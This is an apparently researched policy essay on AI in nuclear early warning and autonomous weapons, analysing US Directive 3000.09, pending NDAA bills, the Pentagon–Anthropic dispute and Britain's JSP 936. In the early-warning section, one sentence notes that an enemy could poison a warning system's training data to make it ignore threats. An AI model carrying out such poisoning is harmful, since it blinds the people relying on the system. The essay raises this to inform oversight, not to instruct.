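Posen warned in 1982 that conventional attacks on Soviet radars and submarines could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Specialists now call the underlying problem entanglement, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, communications and bases. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they also detect conventional ones and alert the defences that shoot them down. An enemy whose conventional missiles keep being intercepted therefore has a sound military reason to blind those satellites. Washington would then be less able to see a nuclear attack coming, and could not rule out that this was the purpose. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear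 response.

Even if people make every decision in this chain, AI could make a bad one more likely. Military planners normally check whether a proposed strike would threaten the enemy's nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that decision-support software trained on incomplete data could give this danger too little weight and lead to strikes on nuclear command facilities. A database might list a bunker as an army headquarters and omit its nuclear role, much as the American database omitted the school at Minab.

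Attacks on entangled systems have already happened. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and in June 2025 drones hidden in lorries destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, yet Russia responded only with conventional weapons. These cases are good evidence that such attacks need not lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. It would have been much more alarmed if American drones had hit the same radar.

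### Searching for submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons would survive an enemy's first strike to retaliate. States protect these weapons mainly by hiding them in submarines or moving them on lorries. Cheap autonomous vehicles that can search for weeks threaten both methods.

The Arms Control Association expects mobile launchers on land to become vulnerable before submarines do, as drone swarms search for the launchers and software combines the results with radar and satellite data. Analysts have suggested placing swarms of underwater drones in the narrow passages that submarines use, but the association says the necessary sensors are still immature.

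A search can be dangerous even if it would not find every launcher. If a state has 50 mobile launchers, and a rival's drones have an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 0.5% (0.9^50). The rival would be reckless to try. But the owner would expect an attack to leave it with just five launchers, and might doubt that their missiles could get past the rival's defences. It could respond by putting more warheads on missiles that are ready to launch on warning, before an attack arrives, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

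In a crisis, the drones could cause fear even if their owner had sent them only to observe, because the other side could mistake them for armed ones. If a software fault made one crash into a nuclear missile launcher, the crash could look like the start of an attack on the whole nuclear force. The earlier examples also involved mistaken attacks, but this target is far more sensitive. A promise about who decides to launch nuclear weapons would not prevent such a mistake.

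### Warning, advice, targeting and launch

In a nuclear crisis, AI could help to detect an attack, advise leaders on how to respond, choose targets for conventional or nuclear weapons, or decide to launch. Public debate concentrates on the launch decision, which governments least want to hand over to AI.

The American early-warning system already uses semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and AI could improve how it processes, verifies and presents the information, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). Better processing could give leaders more time. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less, so a president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

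Nobody has examples of a real nuclear attack on which to train a warning system. Developers would have to use simulations, and the software might learn patterns that occur only in the simulations. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, add that an enemy could poison the training data to make a system ignore particular threats. The system could therefore raise false alarms or miss real attacks.

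### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the US-Canadian air-defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because exercise data had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, but within minutes officers had checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles.

On 3 June 1980, American displays again showed incoming missiles. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers found that the sensors had detected nothing, and engineers later traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

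The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because it came from the sensors themselves. Satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five missiles from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and he distrusted the new system. Petrov could not have launched anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But he kept it from reaching them as a confirmed attack when relations were very tense, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

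Human checkers compared the warning with other evidence and judged whether it made sense. Software could make the comparison too, perhaps faster. Petrov's judgement about what an American attack would look like is harder to automate because it did not come from the sensor data.

That judgement matters because the chance that an alarm is real depends on when it sounds. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on a quiet day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. If the chance rises to one in 1,000 during a severe crisis, about half of alarms will be real. Officers therefore have less reason to dismiss an alarm during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

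If AI then cut false alarms to one day in 10,000, about 99% of alarms on a quiet day would still be false, but officers would see one only about every 27 years. When they needed to doubt the system, they might never have had to do so before.

### Perimeter

The closest thing to a machine that launches nuclear weapons is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the "Dead Hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership.

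According to the most detailed accounts by former Soviet officers, leaders would first have to activate the Soviet Perimeter system in a crisis. It would then check whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether contact with the high command had been lost. If both had happened, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

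It is unclear how much this crew could decide for itself. Some former officials described a fully automatic system, while others said that the Soviet Union considered one and rejected it. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not said publicly how it works now or whether it uses modern AI. The original system relied on fixed conditions, so it did not need machine learning.

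Perimeter might have made a hasty launch less likely. Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. However, it also carried the risk that a mistaken activation, an accidental explosion and a communications failure would coincide.

A state could also use automation to frighten a rival. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Threats of nuclear war are hard to make credible because carrying them out would be disastrous for both sides. A leader who has visibly given up the choice of whether to launch avoids this problem. Governments may therefore have a reason to automate a launch, although the Soviet Union gained little deterrence from Perimeter because it kept the system secret.

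### Promises to keep people in the launch decision

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. Britain separately promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI.

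On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such statement with the United States, but it covers only the decision itself. The American policy is broader because the word "informing" in it arguably covers early warning and advice too.

Congress added a statement of policy to the defence act that Biden signed in December 2024. It says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is weaker than the ban on AI launch decisions that the Senate has since proposed.

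The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 with resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding.

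The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani report that the United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and that Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. The votes do not show that the nuclear powers want machines to launch their weapons. India, which abstained, told a UN disarmament debate in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

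President Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

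A meeting the same day between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did produce a written declaration. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had proposed that all three leaders commit to meaningful human control over nuclear use. The dialogue could still take up that proposal, although the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration sets out no steps for managing nuclear risks.

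Other countries continue to press nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons did so on 4 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference.

### What a promise leaves open

A government could keep its promise that a human will make the launch decision and still start a nuclear war because of an AI error. Software might report an attack with 99% confidence, a second program might recommend launching before the missiles arrive, and a president with six minutes left might agree, with almost no chance to discover that the warning was wrong. The broader American wording requires people in the earlier steps too, but it sets no minimum time for those steps and does not require people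 to check the warning against evidence the software has not processed.

The promises about launch also do not restrict conventional targeting. A state could send autonomous drones to follow another's mobile launchers, or let software put an entangled command post on a target list, while keeping its own nuclear weapons entirely under human control. The Trump-Xi understanding might cover some of these uses, depending on what counts as a "major" action and as human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

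Even a promise limited to keeping a person in control of nuclear launches is hard to verify, because inspectors who can count missiles still cannot see whether software waits for human approval. A government could show them officers at their desks in a launch centre, but that would prove only that the officers were there that day, and the government could change the software after the visit. Letting a rival examine the code might reveal how to disable the system, so no nuclear power is likely to allow it. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that secrecy about military AI leads states to assume the worst about one another.

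The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is still fairly believable, because leaders have their own strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons. Those reasons are less likely to keep AI out of early warning, where faster analysis looks useful and the loss of control is less obvious.

States can reduce this risk without trusting a rival. The Arms Control Association recommends separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants each country to hold regular "fail-safe" reviews of its own nuclear weapons and connected systems. These reviews could test whether officers would still notice a false alarm after years of accurate warnings and have time to challenge it.

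## What do US rules require, and how are they changing?

Promises about nuclear launch don't cover conventional weapons. In the United States, the main rule for conventional autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for itself and can rewrite without asking Congress. In early December 2026, the latest public version was still the one from January 2023, although President Trump had ordered an update six months earlier. Senators also wanted to turn much of the directive into law.

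### Taking a drone through Directive 3000.09

Suppose the US Army wants to buy the desert drone described earlier, which searches a border zone for mobile missile launchers and gives a supervising soldier eight seconds to stop an attack. The drone is autonomous even with the soldier supervising, because its operators choose only a class of target and the software finds the individual launchers. The directive therefore requires a senior review, and would still require one if the drone also had a mode in which an operator picks each launcher.

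Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they defend crewed ships or occupied bases against urgent or mass attacks, as Phalanx does, and target objects, not people. Supervised weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations are also exempt, as are non-lethal devices that disable equipment without striking it.

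The exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles is the most worrying for escalation. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, it is not limited to defending against urgent or mass attacks. In a crisis, two rivals' uncrewed boats might follow each other at close range for weeks, each with a gun that can fire by itself. A supervisor could still stop the gun and the rules of engagement would still apply, but senior officials would never have to consider whether arming the boats this way was wise.

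The Army's drone searches for targets, so it is not exempt from needing three officials' approval before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment over its use and that it will stay within the time and area commanders intend. They also check its protection against tampering, the risk to anything other than its targets, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review.

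The directive then requires realistic trials against an adversary who adapts, whichever purchasing route the Army uses. The standard depends on the potential consequences of an unintended attack, and the directive sets no maximum error rate. An official could therefore insist on stricter trials for a drone that will patrol a tense border than for one meant for an ongoing war.

The drone needs a second review before the Army can put it into service. In this review, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research. By then the Army must have shown that soldiers can understand the controls, that someone is monitoring for changes in the drone's surroundings, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

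In the earlier example, the drone mistook a water lorry for a launcher because its software had learned from pictures taken in woodland. The directive could catch this problem because it requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Approval for use in a European forest should therefore not be enough for use in a desert. But somebody has to notice the difference and judge it substantial, and a commander who badly wants the drone may not be the best person to decide.

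In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews, but not the directive's requirements for testing or for limits on time and area. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of Congress's 2026 defence act, requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons for it, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The law will help Congress notice if waivers become routine, but it probably won't stop a bad one in time, because many crises are over in 30 days.

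### Which unintended attacks the directive covers

The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Several clauses are meant to prevent such engagements. One requires a weapon to break off or ask for more input if it cannot finish an engagement within its limits. Others call for resistance to hacking, monitoring after the weapon enters service, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

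The directive calls for reducing the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean never attacking anything. Accepting some risk is reasonable because every weapon has some error rate. But the directive leaves officials to decide how much is acceptable, and an error rate that is tolerable in a war could be far too high in a crisis.

These clauses deal mainly with accidental escalation, in which a weapon hits something it should not have. The directive never mentions escalation, and it offers little protection against inadvertent escalation. If a commander sends drones against an air-defence radar without realising that the other side also uses it to detect nuclear attacks, the engagement is still the one the commander intended. The reviewers could raise the problem themselves, but nothing on their list requires them to consider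 how another government would interpret the attack.

A harder case is a drone that correctly recognises and destroys an enemy radar after its commanders have stopped wanting any shooting. The attack is unintended if intent means what commanders want at the moment of attack, but not if it means what they wanted at launch. The directive does not specify which meaning applies. The difference matters most for weapons that fly for hours without a radio link. Such weapons are also hard to reconcile with the principle that people should be able to deactivate a misbehaving system. A timer that disarms the drone might satisfy that principle, but it would not help if a fault appeared well before the timer ran out.

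### Why people think it requires a human in the loop

The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commanders can exercise by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. It does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people believe it does, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in it. The senior review exists to decide which of these weapons to allow, so it would have little purpose if they were forbidden. The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons that target people, although the exemptions for defensive weapons do not cover them.

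Officials have encouraged the confusion. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's copy of the story, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Phalanx has selected and fired at targets by itself for decades, so the second claim can be true only if Phalanx's older software does not count as AI. Even if both claims accurately describe current practice, they are not rules, and the Pentagon could change the practice without breaking the directive.

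### The January memo and the break with Anthropic

In the AI strategy memo he issued on 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", and he provided for a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. The memo does not repeal Directive 3000.09 or order anyone to take people out of decisions to attack, although some critics read it as the end of human control over weapons.

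The critics have a point about that board, because Directive 3000.09 is itself a policy, not a statute. A waiver from the board might also fall outside the new reporting law, which covers waivers made "under" the directive. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the board in this way.

The memo also called for the Pentagon's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. This conflicted with the terms of Anthropic, which did not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon already used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day be important for national defence.

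Pentagon officials replied that they did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

The dispute was about who should set the limits more than about any weapon then in use, since there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had put a large general model in one. The Pentagon's position is partly persuasive, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work when a mission depends on it. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when no law requires human approval of an attack, because it would allow the use of a fully autonomous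 weapon that had passed the directive's reviews.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its published terms bar the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction resembles Anthropic's but depends on what those rules require, and Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of each attack. OpenAI's technical terms may therefore limit this use more than its legal terms do. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

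That argument works for a jammed drone but is weaker for targeting in general, because a cloud model could still produce a list of targets that someone then loads onto drones. OpenAI also said that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a looser directive would not weaken the terms. But a contract binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon can turn to another, as it did here.

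### New targeting doctrine and an overdue update

In April 2026, without telling the public, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the procedures American forces use to choose what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported in June that a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The chapter also suggests that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

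The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise anyone to use a weapon that the directive would block. It also recognises that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. But doctrine shapes what staff officers train for and what they ask industry to build. If they plan for machines that start attacks, the Pentagon will have a strong reason to change the rules to allow such machines.

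In early June 2026, Trump directed the military and other national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* ("The Pentagon sees a wider role for AI"), a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story.

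The 90 days ran out in early September, and three months later no updated directive was public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Publication matters for domestic accountability, and also because foreign governments can read the 2023 directive and get at least a rough idea of what American weapons are allowed to do. A secret replacement would not give them that information.

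Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul, but even a small change could have large effects. In its example, tanks scatter before a drone swarm arrives. If the new version allowed a "specific target group" to include any tank that might have belonged to the original formation, a swarm that searched a wide area for those tanks would count as semi-autonomous and no longer need senior review. The Pentagon could then truthfully say it had kept every safeguard for autonomous weapons, even though those safeguards would cover fewer weapons.

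### Two bills and what the Senate committee made of them

Congress could prevent such changes by writing the rules into law. Each year it passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons in its draft for 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the draft to the Anthropic dispute. The draft would not ban autonomous weapons, despite the article's title.

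The committee drew mainly on two Democratic bills. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. Four days later, Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The committee's Republican majority accepted most of the Coons-Reed text and substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association. The main differences are these:

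| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill | Kelly bill | Committee text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a weapon | Clear procedures to deactivate its functions | A means for people to deactivate it | A means to end an attack, "when appropriate given system design" | Methods for intervention or termination |
| Records | Technology must be auditable | No specific duty to log attacks | Target data, software logic and operators' actions | Target data and logic |
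| Incidents | No central collection | No central collection | Repository, including near misses | Repository, including near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | No AI decision to launch | No specific rule | No AI decision to launch or detonate |

The Coons-Reed bill would make it American policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight. Much of the rest of the bill copies the 2023 directive, but each approval would expire after three years, and weapons that the old process had exempted could also need a review.

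Coons and Reed would also extend the reviews beyond weapons to other AI. This is potentially their most important change, because the current directive does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, even though a bad target list can do more harm than a faulty drone. But the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that this includes Maven.

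A weapon without continuous human monitoring could still be legal under the Coons-Reed bill if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notified the defence committees. Any one of those committees could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. Unlike the present law on waivers, this would give Congress a say before such a weapon was used. The committee veto might not survive a court challenge, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a veto that a single chamber of Congress could use against the executive, and a veto by one committee looks at least as vulnerable.

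Kelly's bill concentrates on what people can do after launch. Operators should be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. These duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and when appropriate given the system's design. The second qualifier is a serious weakness, because a company that designed a drone without a radio could say that supervision was not appropriate given its design. Manual control during jamming may also be impossible, because the enemy is jamming the link the operator needs.

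Kelly's provision is stricter about testing. Before the military could use an unsupervised autonomous weapon, a separate team would have to attack it with jamming, false signals and other tricks, and the director of the operational testing office would then have to certify it. A significant software update or a change of surroundings would require new tests. The current policy, from 2023, gives the testing director no such veto, although some news coverage, including an article in Small Wars Journal, described Kelly's provision as putting that policy into law. The committee's draft would also rely on the testing office, despite the planned cut to the office's budget.

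The draft's nuclear clause would turn part of the existing American promise into law, but it covers only the decision to launch or detonate. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

The incident repository could improve the evidence about unintended escalation more than any other provision. Kelly's version would require the military to report cases in which a system selected a target against its commander's intent, even if it never fired, such as a drone locking on to the wrong ship and then losing it.

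Kelly models his bill on aviation safety. Pilots report near misses partly because the system protects those who do, and the bill would likewise let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal. The Pentagon would look for patterns and brief Congress twice a year. Because the briefings would be classified, they would not reassure a rival government, but they could stop the military from repeating a mistake across a fleet.

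To calculate an error rate, the military would have to record how many objects its weapons had assessed as well as the number of incidents, and neither bill clearly requires the first count. Five wrong selections would be alarming among 500 assessed objects but might be excellent among five million. A commander who sees only the incident totals could also rate units that report honestly below units that hide their mistakes.

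The House proposal would count a failure to obey a disengage command as an AI incident. This is narrower than the Senate's list but easier to apply, because people can agree on whether a system stopped when told to. The House version of the bill would also order updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Separately, the House Armed Services Committee proposed regional centres for testing weapons, which could make realistic trials easier to arrange.

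### The bill in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The House committee approved its version of the defence bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Neither bill passed its full chamber. On 30 June the House rejected the terms for debating its bill, which would also have attached a contested measure on voter eligibility to it. On 14 July a Senate motion to limit debate on whether to take up its version won by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. Both of these floor votes were procedural, so they are poor evidence of what legislators think about autonomous weapons.

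Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, which gives Republicans a reason to finish the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process on 3 December for a vote on a large package that might include the bill. The two parties were still arguing over whether to cut off money for the war with Iran, and the final text was not yet public. Negotiators could keep the Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons, weaken them or drop them.

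If the bill fails, its supporters will be in a stronger position next year. Reed is in line to become chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). But a new bill would take months, and in the meantime the Pentagon could publish its revised directive or simply start using it. The Pentagon also wants the new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

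### Should Congress write the details into law?

Supporters of the Senate text think safeguards this important should not depend on whoever runs the Pentagon. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, an article for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomes the text's reviews and incident repository. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to use the defence bill to protect safety, ethics and legal obligations.

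The events of 2026 are a strong argument for a statute. That year, Hegseth provided a way to waive policies, the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine without telling the public, and the president ordered a new directive that nobody outside government has seen. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees the House and Senate bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power to make policy by itself. With a statute, a future administration would at least have to ask Congress before removing the reviews.

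Horowitz and Kahn object that the proposals regulate in too much detail, and the Coons-Reed bill is a good example. It would put into federal law a requirement that can depend on changes to a weapon's "state transition matrix", a description of how a system moves from one state to another. That may suit today's software, but a weapon built differently in ten years might have no such matrix, and Congress is slow to amend technical laws.

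The workload is another problem. If all of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects needed approval every three years, officials would have to do about 100 reviews a year, or two a week, on top of those for new systems. They would probably either delay useful software or approve most of it after a quick look. A rushed review might be worse than none if commanders then assumed that somebody had checked the weapon carefully.

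The bill sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" according to how much danger a failure would pose to human life, but it doesn't specify how much judgment either level requires. The Pentagon could therefore put a weapon in the higher-risk group and still treat it exactly like one in the lower-risk group.

Horowitz and Kahn are right that engineering procedures belong in a policy that experts can revise, but that doesn't justify leaving everything to policy. Congress could require independent testing, records of attacks, reports of near misses and prompt notice of any waiver, and let the Pentagon work out the methods. These duties would still make sense if the technology changed completely.

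Neither Kelly's bill nor the Coons-Reed bill mentions escalation, and the Coons-Reed bill would make it easier to overlook. The under secretary for policy takes part in both reviews today and, of all the officials involved, has the job that comes closest to considering how China or Russia would react if the weapon fired. The bill would end that role and give the reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would have to consult only the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before a weapon enters service.

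## What rules do other militaries follow?

Of Britain, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine, only Britain has published rules on military AI comparable in detail to the American directive. China has published principles for foreign readers, but not the rules its own forces follow. More is known about what Israel and Ukraine do with AI than about what their rules allow. NATO has principles, but leaves decisions on the use of force to its members.

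| | Who may authorise force | Testing and explanation | Who is responsible | Is escalation named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Commanders within set limits; ministers for very sensitive targets | Detailed public rules | Named people at each stage | Not among the listed harms |
| NATO | Each member, under its own rules | Broad principles | Each member | Not in the principles |
| China | Party leaders at the top; little public detail below | Principles only | People, in general terms | Yes, in a diplomatic paper |
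| Russia | Commanders; little public detail | General statements | People, in general terms | No clear public rule |
| Israel | Military officers; detailed rules secret | No detailed public rule | No public rule specific to AI | No clear public rule |
| Ukraine | Commanders and operators | No detailed public rule | No public rule specific to AI | No clear public rule |

### Britain's rules on dependable AI

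The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to almost all military AI, from personnel software to weapons. It explicitly includes decision-support systems, which the American directive leaves out, so a British version of Maven would have to comply with JSP 936.

Britain's JSP 936 does not ban any type of weapon. It calls for "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use, but says that people exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement". A commander who limits a drone's targets, area and flight time before launch could arguably meet this requirement, so in practice the British standard may be closer to the American one than its wording suggests.

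Other documents determine who may order an attack. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes a directive that defines what British forces may target and who can take which decisions. Someone with the necessary authority must accept any risk to civilians, while ministers and senior officials decide on very sensitive targets. This could help prevent inadvertent escalation, because ministers could keep for themselves the decisions about targets such as radars that also warn of nuclear attack.

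Human approval of each target will be hard to maintain at the pace some officers want. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day. One person working around the clock would have about 29 seconds to approve each, so most decisions would have to go to junior officers or software.

Who approves the AI itself depends on its risk rating. The most serious cases go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. But the rating measures the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. If the team behind the desert drone assumed that its supervisor would catch mistakes within eight seconds, they could rate it as fairly safe and avoid senior review.

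The testing rules are stronger. They call for a separate team to check a system using data its developers did not train it on. Where possible, this data should include cases outside the conditions the system was designed for. Such tests might have exposed the drone's trouble with water lorries. JSP 936 accepts that engineers may be unable to explain an individual decision and relies on testing to establish the overall risk, which is sensible because explanations can be unreliable. Officials must also identify who is responsible for each contribution to the result, such as the correctness of the training data, and review these responsibilities when a system's use changes.

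JSP 936 lists physical injury, psychological injury and discrimination among the harms, but not a rival government's reaction to an attack. It comes closest to covering escalation where it requires consideration of "cascaded failures" between connected systems. A diligent team might apply this requirement to a clash with an enemy's swarm, though most would probably think only of British systems.

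It is hard to know how closely staff follow these rules. In its cover note, the ministry says the rules are in many ways an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to plan how they will. Each major defence organisation has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The detailed risk assessment toolkit is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a related tool created with the ministry's research laboratory.

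### The British debate over letting weapons choose

In May 2026, British ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose targets, according to the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove the human when required because "our adversaries won't care". He insisted this was consistent with existing policy.

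Britain's 2022 defence AI policy requires human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets, but doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each attack. Carns said some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

Britain told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It used the term for weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility, so the assurance rules out less than it appears to. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a House of Lords inquiry, had criticised an earlier British definition. That definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent", which would exclude existing systems from the category. JSP 936 no longer requires such understanding. A missile that searches an area for its own target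 could still count as autonomous under the US definition but not as "fully autonomous" under the British one.

Carns resigned in June, according to KSAT's *Britain sets out a plan for future defense* (2026). Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer. Human control remains an open question. The June investment plan promised new policy frameworks for dependable AI and its responsible use, according to *DefTech and the DIP*, a summary by the industry group techUK. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, has since told Parliament that people must be involved when weapons detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

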